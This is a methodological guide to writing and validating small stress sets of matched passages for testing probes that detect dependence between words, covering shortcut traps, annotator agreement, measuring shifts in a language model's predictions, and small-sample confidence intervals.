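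Anna's choice now determines Ben's. His could be either side until we know that she chose heads, and then it must be tails. The marked words are the same in both passages, in the same order and with six words between them, so none of these features distinguishes the passages.

Even in the independent passage, "tails" may be more predictable after "heads" than it would be with a fair coin, because writers like contrasts. This is one more misleading feature that should not affect the probe's output.

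Both passages in the coin pair contain the same shortcuts, so a probe that used only those shortcuts would give both the same label and get one wrong. A stronger design reverses the shortcut by putting it only in the independent passage, so that the probe would get both wrong.

Marks and Tegmark used such a reversal to check whether truth probes were detecting likely text rather than truth. For statements like "The city of Paris is in France", truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that a large Llama 2 model assigned to the statement. For negated statements, the correlation was −0.63. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country is still France, which makes the sentence false.

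They also trained a probe to tell likely endings from unlikely ones in text unrelated to facts. It was accurate on true and false Spanish translations, where truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95, but worse than chance on sets where the correlation was negative. So a probe that relies on likelihood can score well on an ordinary set of true and false statements, and testing it on a set where true statements tend to be less likely can reveal the problem.

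The table adds four more invented pairs to the coin pair.

| Independent passage | Matched dependent passage | Shortcuts it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Anna tossed her coin and got *heads*. Ben tossed his coin and got *tails*. | Anna bet on one side of the coin, *heads*. Ben bet on the other side, *tails*. | Shared topic, repeated words and parallel form (in both passages) |
| Because it was raining, Ines and Karl each played chess with a different neighbour. Ines *won*. Karl *lost*. | It was raining. Ines and Karl played chess with each other. Ines *won*. Karl *lost*. | "Because" (reversed) |
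| Both offices open at nine and close at five. Leo in Chile and Maya in Norway each own a car and a bike. Leo went to work by *car* and Maya by *bike*. | Leo and Maya share one car and one bike. Leo went to work by *car*. Both offices open at nine and close at five. Maya went to work by *bike*. | Closeness (reversed: 3 words apart, then 14) |
| Nadia in Wales and Luis in Peru each ordered a violin. Nadia *kept* her violin. Luis *returned* his violin. | Nadia ordered a violin and a lawnmower but could afford only one. She *kept* the violin. She *returned* the lawnmower. | Shared topic and repeated words (reversed) |
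| Noor and Jan work in different countries. Noor picked the *morning* shift. Jan picked the *evening* shift. | A clinic had one morning shift and one evening shift to fill, and only Noor and Jan to fill them. Noor picked the *morning*, and the *evening* went to Jan. | Parallel form (reversed); length, if short passages in the corpus are mostly dependent |

Each dependent passage states a fact that links two outcomes but doesn't by itself settle either one. For example, if Ines and Karl played each other, we can infer from her win that he lost.

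Most pairs should reverse only one or two shortcuts and hold the others steady. If every pair reversed every shortcut, a failure would not show which shortcut was responsible. McCoy and colleagues took similar care with HANS, for instance by using items for the word-overlap rule that fell under neither of the narrower rules.

A weakness of all five pairs is that their outcomes are opposites or alternatives, like "won" and "lost". A full set should also include independent passages in which both coins land heads, and dependent ones in which two friends bet on the same side.

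### Traps

**A common cause.** Ana's and Ben's umbrellas were dependent when the passage didn't mention the rain, and any other unmentioned common cause has the same effect. In the table, Leo lives in Chile and Maya in Norway because a storm could make both of them drive if they lived in the same town. Other hidden causes include a shared employer, a public holiday and a flu outbreak.

Stating the common cause of two events can make them independent. But many readers would still call two umbrellas on a rainy day related, so such pairs are a poor choice for a set of clear cases.

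Two independent events can become dependent when the passage also mentions a consequence they share. Suppose Tom rolls a die and gets 3, and Ria rolls another and gets 4. The rolls are independent, so the probability of Ria's 4 is one in six whatever Tom rolled. But if the passage adds that the total was 7, Tom's 3 makes Ria's 4 certain. The total alone would leave her 4 at one in six, so the dependence comes from knowing both the total and Tom's roll. A writer can easily add such a detail by accident, for instance by mentioning that the pair's combined score won a prize.

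It matters whether the passage reports the consequence as something that happened by itself. In *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) distinguish between observing a value, which changes what we should expect of its causes, and setting it from outside, which does not. Suppose smoke sensors in two distant warehouses share an alarm that rings if either detects smoke. If the alarm rang and one sensor detected nothing, the other must have detected smoke. But if a technician set the alarm off by hand for a drill, we can't infer anything about either sensor from the ringing. These two passages would make a legitimate matched pair, but readers have to think a little to work them out, and a stress set needs cases that are clear to people.

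Marked words can be independent even when one event causes the other, if the passage already states the link between them. In "Mia stayed at home to nurse Omar, who was *ill*, and *missed* her train", the marked words are independent by the definition used here, although his illness caused her to miss the train. The passage says that she stayed at home, and given that, the illness tells us nothing more about whether she missed the train. The dependent passages in the table avoid this by leaving both outcomes open.

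Matched passages can differ in more than dependence, because changing one thing in a sentence often forces other changes. In Spanish, as Amini and colleagues explain, making a programmer female turns "el programador talentoso" into "la programadora talentosa", so the article and adjective change along with the noun. The negated cities reverse the relation between truth and likelihood, but they also add the word "not", which some truth probes handle badly, so a failure on them could come from either change.

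The coin pair has this fault too, because only the dependent passage contains "other". A probe could classify both passages correctly just by detecting that word. One remedy is to use "other" in an independent passage as well: "Anna tossed one coin and got *heads*. Ben tossed the other coin and got *tails*." The passages in a pair must differ somehow, since identical passages would have the same label, but a writer can avoid repeating the same difference in pair after pair.

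Another reason to keep the marked words the same within a pair is that a difference between the words, such as "tails" in one passage and "lost" in the other, could outweigh any difference in dependence. When Marks and Tegmark plotted activations taken at the last word of a statement, the statements sometimes grouped by that word. Those ending in "China" grouped together whether they were true or false.

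**Odd passages.** The sentences in "The volcano tossed a coin and got *heads*. A spoon paid its *taxes*" are certainly unrelated, but a probe could get them wrong because the text is so strange. McCoy and colleagues avoided strange sentences by choosing words that fit together in every combination, so HANS has no sentence like "The book read the student". They also used only verbs that occurred at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that unpredictable words hardly affected their grammar probe, which is mildly reassuring, but a probe for content may be more sensitive.

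A passage can be odd even when each of its sentences is normal. Ordinary writing rarely puts two unrelated facts next to each other without a reason, so a sentence about a tap repair in Leeds followed by one about rainfall in Peru makes an unusual text. A passage that compares two people doing the same kind of thing has a purpose, and their outcomes stay independent. If some odd passages remain, the dependent passages paired with them should be about as odd.

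### Writing freely, from templates or with a language model

A small set doesn't need automation. Gardner and colleagues spent one to three minutes on each edited item for most of their datasets, and about 15 minutes on each grammar item. At one to three minutes each, 24 passages would take 24 to 72 minutes, plus checking time. Gardner and colleagues recommend that the people who created a dataset write its contrast sets, because it is hard to explain to outside workers what the dataset is meant to test.

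Free writing gives the most variety, and the writer can notice a hidden common cause while choosing the details. But writers have habits. They might always mention the woman first, or always use different countries to make events independent. A second writer should look for patterns like the one in the table, where "in different countries" and its variants occur in three of the five independent passages and in none of the dependent ones.

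Templates make such patterns easier to control. HANS kept a sentence's structure fixed and changed only the nouns and verbs, so the researchers could trace failures to particular constructions. For example, BERT was right on 39% of items like the one where "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" does not imply "The actor saw the doctor", but on none of those that swapped subject and object. Both templates test the word-overlap rule, so a set built from only one of them would have misrepresented how BERT handles the rule in general. For the same reason, twelve passages from one template provide much less information than twelve with different structures.

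Amini and colleagues object that templates cover only a narrow part of real language, so they used a program to edit natural Spanish sentences, changing the gender or number of a noun and of every word that had to agree with it. Ordinary probes detected a noun's gender from the activations for the whole sentence with over 90% accuracy. When they added the edited sentences to the data, accuracy fell to around 60%, close to chance. The probes had apparently relied on other parts of the sentence that tend to occur with one gender.

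Editing natural text can produce odd sentences. Their program changes only part of the sentence, so "The woman gave birth to 6 babies" becomes "The man gave birth to 6 babies". For dependence, a sensible compromise is to edit a held-out passage from the corpus by hand. This keeps the vocabulary and style of the training data, and the writer can fix anything odd.

A language model can produce hundreds of candidate passages in minutes, but it may make the same mistakes as the probe, such as treating two umbrellas as independent. Gardner and colleagues note more generally that automatically editing an item so that its right answer changes usually requires a system that can already do the task.

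Machine-made labels also contain errors. Wang and colleagues made their ungrammatical training sentences by random edits and had a language model check a sample of 5,000 pairs. It judged 93.72% of the edited sentences to be ungrammatical. An error rate of 6% does little harm in a large training set, but in a stress set of 24 passages it would mean one or two wrong labels on average. A language model is more useful for suggesting situations, such as shifts at a clinic or a shared car, for a person to turn into passages.

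### Fixing the set before the run

The last step is to finish the passages, their labels and the predictions before the probe processes any passages. Gardner and colleagues wrote their items without looking at a system's answers, because seeing the answers biases the writer towards that system's quirks. They accept trying out a handful of items beforehand to learn which phenomena are worth the effort, as long as this stays separate from the real writing.

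Looking at the probe's results before finalizing the passages could bias the test in either direction. Someone who keeps only the passages the probe gets wrong can make almost any probe look bad. Someone who wants the probe to pass will find faults in the passages it got wrong. In the invented example, the probe mislabels 8 of the 12 independent passages. The team could probably think of some far-fetched link in several of those 8, but it would have no reason to look as hard at the other 4. Any search for such links should cover all 24 passages and happen before the probe is run.

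The written record should list which shortcuts each pair reverses and which probe outputs to expect under each explanation. For the chess pair, a probe that detects dependence should output "independent" and then "dependent". A probe that relies on "because" should output these in the reverse order. One that relies on how close the marked words are should output "dependent" both times, as only one word separates them in each passage. Gardner and colleagues likewise recommend labelling edits by type in advance, since sorting errors into types afterwards is less reliable.

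The team should also choose the layer, the positions of the activations and the cut-off in advance. A model with dozens of layers allows dozens of slightly different probes, and one of them may pass by luck. The record should state how many errors would make the team give up the claim.

Finally, the passages must stay out of the training data. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like items to the training set, most of the systems did very well on HANS. But BERT still scored zero on some item types that the researchers had held back, so part of the improvement came from learning the particular templates. A team that trains a probe on its stress set to fix a failure needs new passages to test whether the fix worked.

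## Checking the labels with annotators and with the language model

So far, the labels on the 24 passages are only the writer's opinion. Before running the probe, the team can check them by asking other people whether the marked words depend on each other, and by measuring how much the language model's prediction for one marked word changes when the other one changes. The two checks sometimes disagree, because facts that are unrelated in the world can still go together in writing.

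### What to ask people

Annotators read each passage and answer one question about the marked words:

> If the first marked word were different, would you expect a different second word? (Yes / No / Unsure)

"Yes" means dependent and "no" means independent. The answer is "no" for the two coin tosses and "yes" for the bet on one coin. A vaguer question, such as "Are the marked words related?", would not work, because "heads" and "tails" are related as the two sides of a coin.

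Annotators can still misread the question. Some will think about what a writer would put next, and may answer "yes" for the two tosses because a story about two coins is more interesting if they differ. Others will read it as a question about causes. Suppose a storm closed either every school in a town or none, and the passage says that Ana's school was *open* and Ben's was *open*. Closing Ana's school wouldn't close Ben's, so an annotator who thinks about causes will answer "no". But if we learned that Ana's school was closed, we would expect Ben's to be closed too, so the words are dependent.

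A short instruction deals with both problems: "Treat the passage as a report of real events. Suppose you find out that the first marked word was a mistake and should have been the word in brackets. Would you change your mind about what happened in the second case?" The team should supply the word in brackets so that all annotators consider the same change.

### Who should answer

The writer's own judgement is not enough, because the writer already knows the intended answer and has one reading of the passage in mind. A writer who overlooked a hidden common cause while writing the passage can easily miss it again when checking. If each reader has an even chance of noticing it, there is a 7 in 8 chance that at least one of three readers working separately will.

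The annotators should be at least two or three people who didn't write the passages and haven't seen the labels or the probe's outputs. They should work alone and see the passages in random order, with the two passages in each pair far apart. If they saw a pair side by side, they would see which difference the writer had in mind.

It also helps to have a few other people label the same passages using the corpus annotators' instructions. If this group calls the two coin tosses "dependent" and the main group doesn't, the corpus labels mark some relation other than dependence, and the team can learn this without running the probe.

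Careful annotators can still be wrong about chance. *Hot Hands, Streaks and Coin-flips* (2015) describes the gambler's fallacy, for two flips of a fair coin, as the belief that heads is less likely than tails after a first flip of heads. Two earlier works it discusses describe this belief as common. An annotator who holds it might answer "yes" for Anna's and Ben's coins. That answer would be wrong, but it would also show that the passage isn't a clear case, and the team would do better to replace the coins than to dispute the answer. If the corpus annotators held the same belief, the probe may have learned it from their labels.

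The "unsure" option helps catch unclear passages. If two annotators have to choose between "yes" and "no" on an unclear passage and both guess, they will both match the writer's answer a quarter of the time, so about one unclear passage in four would pass the check. Letting annotators answer "unsure" exposes most of these passages. Since the set is supposed to contain only clear cases, a single "unsure" is reason enough to rewrite a passage. Annotators should also have a line for comments, because the writer can learn exactly what to fix from a comment like "maybe they work for the same company".

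### Measuring agreement

The share of passages on which two annotators agree is easy to compute but can mislead, because people who answer without thinking also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement we would expect if each annotator assigned "yes" and "no" at random but in the same proportions as before. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

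Suppose two annotators label all 24 passages, and each calls 12 of them independent and 12 dependent. They disagree on two passages, one in each direction. They agree on 22 of 24, or 92%. Random answers in these proportions would agree half the time (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), so

κ = (0.917 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.83

Now suppose they see only the 12 independent passages. One annotator calls all 12 independent, and the other calls 11 independent and one dependent. Agreement is 11 out of 12, which is again 92%. But random answers in these proportions would also agree on 11/12 of the passages (1 × 11/12 + 0 × 1/12), so

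κ = (0.917 − 0.917) / (1 − 0.917) = 0

Someone who answered "no" 12 times without reading anything would have produced the same numbers, so they can't show whether the annotators read the passages carefully. If both annotators had called all 12 passages independent, kappa would be 0/0, which is undefined. Annotators therefore need to see the dependent passages too.

If "unsure" is allowed as a third answer, the formula stays the same, but p_e gains one more product. Related measures such as Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha work for three or more annotators, and alpha also works when some annotators skipped passages.

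Kappa measures how often the annotators agree with each other, beyond chance, but not whether they agree with the writer. Two annotators could both call a passage dependent when the writer meant it to be independent. With only 24 passages, the team should publish every answer to every passage and treat kappa as a summary.

### What happens when disputed passages go

The team can rewrite a disputed passage and show it to new annotators, or drop it. If the team drops one member of a pair, it should also drop the other, because the comparison within pairs needs both.

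Dropping disputed passages narrows the claim. A team that writes 14 pairs and keeps the 12 that nobody disputed should report both numbers and say that it tested the probe on passages people find clear. The probe's errors are then harder to blame on unclear passages, but its successes are weaker evidence about ordinary text, where many pairs of words are unclear.

Which passages are dropped also matters. If the annotators spotted a real hidden cause, the remaining labels are more accurate. But if a shared topic or the word "because" misled them, the dropped passages may be the ones most likely to mislead a probe that relies on the same cues, and the remaining set is easier for that probe. The annotators' comments usually show which happened.

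### Unrelated in the world but linked in text

Anna's toss has no effect on Ben's, and almost any annotator who avoids the gambler's fallacy will say so. The language model, however, learned to predict text, and the results people write down for coin tosses aren't distributed like those of fair tosses. If writers tend to contrast the two results, or to repeat the first one, Ben's result would depend on Anna's in text.

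There is some evidence of this in models' own output. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) had several older OpenAI models generate sequences of coin flips. text-davinci-003 switched between heads and tails more often than a real coin would, which makes each flip depend on the one before. GPT-4 did so to a lesser degree, and the ChatGPT model of the time showed no clear tendency. These were long sequences rather than two tosses in a story, so the result shows only that such dependence can occur and that it varies between models.

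A preference for one side does not by itself make two flips dependent. Even if a model strongly favored "heads" for Ben, the two words would be independent as long as its probability for "heads" was the same whatever Anna got. Llama-3 showed a strong bias toward heads in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024), answering heads all 660 times it was asked to flip a coin, at temperatures from 0 to 1. (Temperature sets how much randomness goes into the choice of each word.) People have a milder form of this bias and start over 80% of their made-up sequences with heads.

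We have to change the first word and see whether the prediction for the second changes, because the probability of the second word alone doesn't show whether it depends on the first. Asking a chat model whether the tosses are independent would not replace this measurement. The model might correctly answer that they are, even if its predictions for the second word changed with the first.

### Measuring the shift

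The procedure takes two runs of the model per passage. In the first run, the model gets the passage up to the second marked word, and the team records the probability of every possible next word. In the second run, the first marked word is different ("tails" in place of "heads") and everything else is the same. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the two predictions. With P for the prediction after "heads" and Q for the prediction after "tails",

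D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log[P(x) / Q(x)]

where the sum runs over all possible second words x. It is zero if the predictions are identical and grows as they move apart.

Here is an invented example in which only two words are possible. In the passage with two coins, the model prefers a contrast. It gives "tails" a probability of 0.6 after "heads" and 0.4 after "tails". With natural logarithms, the divergence is

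0.6 × log(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.6) ≈ 0.08

In the passage with the bet, the model gives "tails" a probability of 0.95 after "heads" and 0.05 after "tails", so the same formula gives about 2.65. Both values are above zero, but the value for the bet is more than 30 times as large.

Looking only at the most probable word would hide this difference, because that word changes from "tails" to "heads" in both passages. *Pitfalls of Dependency-Ready Decoding for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Berrayana, Malon and colleagues, 2026) proves that a divergence of D can change the probability of any word by at most √(D/2), so the top word cannot change if its lead over the runner-up is greater than √(2D). For the two coins, the lead is 0.2 and √(2D) is about 0.4, so the bound does not rule out a change in the top word, even at this small divergence.

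D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) are usually different, although they happen to be equal here, so the team should decide in advance which to use or average the two. A few practical points also affect the result:

- The model should be the one whose activations the probe uses, since another model may have other habits.
- With a left-to-right model, the measurement misses any relevant fact that the passage gives after the second word, such as the total of two dice.
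- The replacement has to suit the passage. In "Anna waited for the *doctor*. Ben, in another city, waited for the *nurse*", replacing "doctor" with "bus" would make the model expect a train or a taxi in the second sentence. The change of topic would then account for most of the divergence.

### Definitions from models that fill in blanks

Researchers who work on masked diffusion language models need such measurements to tell which words a model can safely fill in at the same time. A masked language model, such as BERT, learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. A masked diffusion language model writes whole texts this way, starting with every position hidden and filling in a few at each step. Filling in many positions at once is faster, but the model predicts each position separately. *DAPD* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) repeats an example from earlier work, "The capital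 of ____ is ____", where the model might choose "France" for one blank and "London" for the other because each is plausible alone. Choosing the two words separately is only safe if they are independent, given the words already there.

Most of the checks with the language model compare its prediction for one word before and after the other word is revealed. They differ in what they reveal to the model.

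Berrayana and colleagues reveal the correct word and measure the divergence between the new prediction and the old one. They don't reveal the model's own guess because, when the model is confidently wrong, doing so would only confirm the mistake and could hide a real dependence.

Azangulov, Pandeva and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Conditional Independence Testing*, call a word X "contextually independent" of another word Y at the value y if revealing y leaves the prediction for X unchanged. The value they reveal is a word that the model has sampled. Full independence is stricter, because the prediction must stay the same for every value Y could take. Suppose Anna and Ben each hold one of 100 raffle tickets and there is one prize. Ben's chance of winning is 1% if we don't know Anna's result, 1.01% if we know that she lost, and zero if we know that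 she won. A test that revealed only "lost" would find almost no dependence. For a stress set, the team should therefore try every reasonable replacement for the first marked word, and "independent" should mean that none of them changes the prediction much.

Ringel, Ali and Romano (2026), in *Dependency-Guided Parallel Decoding in Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, deal with this by averaging over the values that are possible under the model. They use the total variation distance instead of the divergence. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and it is easier to interpret because it lies between 0 and 1.

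An older measure, conditional mutual information, is also an average, in this case of the divergence between the prediction with the other word revealed and the prediction with it hidden. Zhang and Hashimoto (2021), in *On the Inductive Bias of Masked Language Modeling*, estimated it from BERT. They hid two words of a sentence, had BERT fill in each in turn given the other, repeated this many times, and averaged the results. They also proved that the error of such an estimate is small when the model's predictions are close to the true probabilities of the text.

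The table gives three of these measures for the invented coin passages, assuming Anna's word is equally likely to be "heads" or "tails".

| Measure | Two separate coins | Bet on one coin |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence between the predictions after "heads" and after "tails" | 0.08 | 2.65 |
| Mutual information | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Average total variation when the first word is revealed | 0.10 | 0.45 |

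All three measures rank the passages in the same order, but their scales differ, so a cut-off for one doesn't work for another.

### How well these estimates work

Zhang and Hashimoto linked the words with the highest estimated conditional mutual information in 389 short sentences, and 58.7% of the links matched the grammatical links that linguists had marked. Linking each word to its neighbour gave 54.1%. A pointwise version, which uses only the words in the sentence, without averaging, gave 52.4%. Averaging therefore seems worthwhile, and its absence may partly explain why Hoover and colleagues, who used a pointwise measure, did no better than linking neighbours.

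One mismatch was in a sentence with "either … or", where the measure linked "or" to "either" and the grammar linked it to one of the nouns it joins. The measure was right about the text, because anyone who sees "either" can expect "or". Zhang and Hashimoto therefore describe such cases as differences in the definition of dependence rather than failed estimates.

All the words in a text depend on its topic, which can make two otherwise unconnected words look dependent, especially in a short passage. Zhang and Hashimoto prove that the topic adds to this apparent dependence by at most twice the uncertainty that remains about the topic once the model has the rest of the text. In a long article about hospitals, the topic is obvious without the two words, so it adds almost nothing. In a two-sentence passage, the marked words may be the best evidence of the topic. This caused the problem when "bus"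 replaced "doctor". A sentence that establishes the topic beforehand would reduce it.

Sudoku is a cleaner test because the rules specify which cells constrain each other. Berrayana and colleagues took 120 small puzzles and revealed seven cells before a model predicted a target cell. When all seven shared a row, column or block with the target, two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, were wrong 1.0% and 0.0% of the time. When none did, they were wrong 60.2% and 19.6% of the time. The models' predictions therefore respond to the right cells when the dependencies are this explicit, but everyday passages leave much more unstated.

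Azangulov and colleagues' method lets the model fill in words together if the divergence is below a chosen threshold. They tested it on long answers to general questions, with thresholds from 0.01 to 0.32. The error from treating words filled in together as independent stayed below the threshold, however many words the model had already filled in during that step. A team with a stress set needs a threshold too, since a divergence of exactly zero is unlikely in real text. The team can use the 12 dependent passages for comparison, since 0.08 is small if the passage about the bet has a divergence of 2.65.

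Measuring one pair of words at a time can miss cases like the two dice, where Tom's roll and the total determine Ria's roll only when taken together. Ringel and colleagues assume that such combinations are rare. Specifically, they assume that revealing several words never shifts a prediction by more than the sum of the words' separate shifts. They tested this on 5,000 prompts with responses and found violations in fewer than 6% of cases. For a stress set, the remedy is to keep the rest of the passage visible during the measurement.

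Ringel and colleagues also trained a small predictor, very like a probe, to estimate the total variation from the model's final activations, because measuring every pair directly would take too long during generation. Its score is the bilinear form h₁ᵀWh₂, rescaled and mapped to the range from 0 to 1. They trained it on shifts measured in the model itself, using about 500,000 examples and no human labels. With the predictor, Dream produced text 1.7 to 2.2 times as fast at similar or better accuracy. This is good evidence that activations contain usable information about dependence, but only indirect evidence of the predictor's accuracy on any given pair of words.

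### Attention as a cheaper estimate

A high attention weight between two positions may not indicate dependence between them. Attention weights are a convenient measure because the model already computes them while processing a text, so no additional runs are needed.

Kim and colleagues tested the idea on artificial sequences of nine numbers. Five were random, and each of the other four was the sum, modulo 3, of two neighbouring random numbers. The researchers therefore knew exactly which positions depended on each other, which they did not know for real text. Attention in the last layers of a small model was higher for a dependent pair than for an independent one about 93% of the time.

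*Attention-Discounted Adaptive Sampler for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) directly compared attention with changes in the model's predictions on real benchmarks. It revealed one word at a time and measured how far the predictions for other hidden words moved. The correlation between attention and this shift was between 0.28 and 0.55. Weighting attention by how uncertain the model still was about the hidden word raised the correlation to between 0.78 and 0.84. This makes sense because a nearly certain prediction has little room to move.

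Berrayana and colleagues are more critical. They rebuilt *DOS* (2026), a method that always fills in the hidden word with the most attention on words already in place, on the theory that such a word has most of what it depends on. When DOS used the first layer's attention, it filled in the words almost exactly from left to right on every task. Attention in that layer tends to fade with distance, so the next word along is usually chosen. On a set of school mathematics problems, LLaDA scored 77% with DOS and 64% when it filled in the clearest predictions first, but plain left-to-right order scored exactly the same as DOS. On full-size Sudoku, where dependencies run in all directions, DOS got 22% of the cells right and the clearest-first method got 39%. Using attention from later layers didn't help with Sudoku.

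This doesn't contradict the correlations, because attention can track dependence fairly well on average and still favour nearby words. DOS also uses attention differently, adding it up over all the words in place rather than comparing two particular words. But closeness is one of the main shortcuts that a stress set is meant to expose, so a measure that may have the same bias is a poor way to check for it. Direct measurement also takes little compute here, since 24 passages with one replacement word each need 48 runs of the model.

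### When people and the model disagree

Each passage now has a human label and a measured dependence. The probe should match whichever of the two it was trained on. The table shows which outputs count as errors for a probe trained on human labels and for one trained on the model's own dependence, as the predictor of Ringel and colleagues was.

| | Model's prediction barely changes | Model's prediction changes a lot |
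|---|---|---|
| **People answer "independent"** | "Dependent" is an error for both probes | "Dependent" is an error only for the probe trained on human labels; "independent" is an error only for the one trained on the model's dependence |
| **People answer "dependent"** | "Independent" is an error only for the probe trained on human labels; "dependent" is an error only for the one trained on the model's dependence | "Independent" is an error for both probes |

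The probe in the invented example learned from human labels, so the 8 independent passages it called "dependent" are all errors, whatever the model predicts. If the team had trained it on the model's own dependence instead, some of those outputs might be correct. For example, if the model's prediction changed a lot in 3 of the 8 passages, only the other 5 would be errors.

The measurement is still useful for a probe trained on human labels. If the probe's errors fall mostly on passages where the language model's prediction changes a lot, the probe may be detecting links between words in text, which probably correlate with the human labels in much of the training corpus.

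If people call a passage dependent but it leaves the model's prediction almost unchanged, the model's activations may contain nothing about the dependence for a probe to find. For example, a weak model might still give "heads" and "tails" equal chances after "Anna bet on one side of the coin, heads. Ben bet on the other side". The invented probe missed one of the 12 dependent passages, and the team should check the model's prediction there before blaming the probe.

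## How much a few dozen sentences can establish

The invented probe classified 8 of the 12 independent passages as "dependent", although it misclassifies only 10% of held-out independent items. Even if the annotators have confirmed every label, twelve passages are very few, so the team has to consider whether chance explains the high error rate.

### Eight errors in 12

Assume that the probe has the same probability p of mislabelling each passage, and that an error on one passage doesn't make an error on another more likely. The probability of exactly k errors in n passages is then

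P(k) = n! / [k! (n − k)!] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

With p = 0.1, the probability of 8 or more errors in 12 is about 3 in a million. That is too unlikely to put down to bad luck, so the team can conclude that the probe does worse on passages like these than on held-out data. With p = 0.5, the error rate of random guessing, the probability is 0.19, so the result doesn't show that the probe is worse than guessing on independent passages.

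The Clopper–Pearson confidence interval applies the formula above to all values of p at once. For 8 errors in 12, its lower end is 35%, the error rate at which 8 or more errors would have a probability of 2.5%. Its upper end is 90%, the rate at which 8 or fewer errors would have that probability. If many such tests were run, at least 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true rate. The actual share is usually higher, so the interval tends to be wider than necessary.

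The Wilson interval is a little narrower. It contains every p that lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the observed error rate p̂, where the standard deviation is the one that p itself implies:

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions, 39% and 86%, are the ends of the interval. The Wilson interval uses the bell curve as an approximation, so its coverage is near 95% but not guaranteed. Both intervals exclude 10% and include 50%.

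The probe made one error on the 12 dependent passages, which gives a Clopper–Pearson interval from 0.2% to 38%. This interval includes the 10% error rate on held-out data. A fair coin is an unlikely explanation, since it would make at most one error in 12 only 0.3% of the time. But a coin weighted to come up "dependent" four times in five, whatever the passage, could plausibly have produced both results. To rule that out, the team has to compare the probe's results on the two kinds of passage.

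### Comparing within pairs

The labels alone are weak evidence that the probe distinguishes dependent passages from independent ones. Only pairs whose two passages got different labels count as evidence. There are either three such pairs, all labeled correctly, or five, with four labeled correctly, depending on which pair contains the dependent passage that the probe missed. A probe that ignored dependence would do at least that well with probability 0.125 in the first case and 0.19 in the second.

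The scores are more useful, because they rank every pair. If they had nothing to do with dependence, the dependent passage would get the higher score in half of all pairs on average. The sign test calculates how often chance alone would do as well as the probe did. For 9 or more correct pairs out of 12,

(220 + 66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 = 0.073

where 4,096 is the number of ways 12 pairs can come out, and the numbers on top count the ways to get 9, 10, 11 and 12 right. This falls just short of the usual 0.05 standard. Ten correct pairs would have met it, at 0.019. The test is one-sided, since the team predicted that the dependent passage would score higher. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction would double the figure to 0.15.

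With three times as many pairs and the same success rate, 27 out of 36, the probability falls to 0.002. If the probe truly ranks 75% of pairs correctly, a test at the 0.05 level has a 39% chance of detecting that it ranks better than chance with 12 pairs, and a 91% chance with 36. A disappointing result on 12 pairs is therefore weak evidence that the probe ranks no better than chance.

### Why the usual error bar fails

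Many evaluations of language models use a simpler interval than either of those above:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √[p̂(1 − p̂) / n]

The Wald interval rests on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many separate measurements approximately follows a bell curve. Unlike Wilson's method, it uses the observed rate to estimate the standard deviation, and this estimate is very inaccurate when the observed rate is close to 0 or 1. For the one error in 12 dependent passages, the interval runs from −7% to 24%. If the probe had made no errors, the interval would have run from 0% to 0%, wrongly implying that 12 passages can prove that a probe never errs.

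Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how often such intervals contain the true value. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each accuracy, they simulated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). The simple interval contained the true accuracy too rarely, especially on the small datasets. Even with 100 items, the nominal 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed items many times to see how much the average varies, also did badly.

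The shortfall can be much greater for a set as small as the invented stress set. Suppose a probe has a true error rate of 10% and a team tests it on 12 passages. The interval contains 10% in only 71% of such tests, mostly because 28% of the tests produce no errors and hence an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval contains 10% in 97% of the same tests.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Bayesian method first treats all error rates as equally likely, then updates on the results, which gives a Beta(1 + errors, 1 + correct) distribution for the true rate. For 8 errors and 4 correct, the middle 95% of Beta(9, 5) runs from 39% to 86%, which matches Wilson's interval to the nearest percentage point. Bowyer and colleagues concede that the simple interval is usually adequate for benchmarks with thousands of items, but the alternatives are about as easy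 to compute and no worse there.

### When the probe makes no errors

A perfect score on 12 independent passages would still leave a one-sided 95% upper limit of 22% on a probe's true error rate. A probe with an error rate of p gets all 12 right with probability (1 − p)^12, which is 5% when p is 22%. A probe that errs on 10% of such passages, the same rate as on held-out data, would get a perfect score 28% of the time.

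The team would need 29 independent passages without an error to show by this method that the error rate is below 10%, and 59 to show that it is below 5%. A single error would raise these numbers considerably.

A small set can provide strong evidence of a serious failure but only weak evidence that a probe is reliable. A probe with an error rate of 10% would be very unlikely to make eight errors on such a set, but a probe with an error rate of 10% or even 15% could plausibly make none.

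### How many passages to write

Four errors in 12 independent passages, or eight in 36, is a sensible limit to set in advance when testing whether the probe does as well here as on held-out data. The table shows how often a probe would reach each limit.

| True error rate on such passages | 4 or more errors in 12 | 8 or more errors in 36 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 21% | 43% |
| 30% | 51% | 89% |
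| 50% | 93% | over 99.9% |

Twelve passages are enough to catch a probe with a 50% error rate. But if the error rate is 30%, three times the rate on held-out data, a test of that size misses the problem about half the time. Tripling the number of passages helps most with moderate failures like this one.

Measuring the error rate takes many more passages than detecting a failure. For a 95% interval that extends m on either side of the estimate, the approximate number is

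n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

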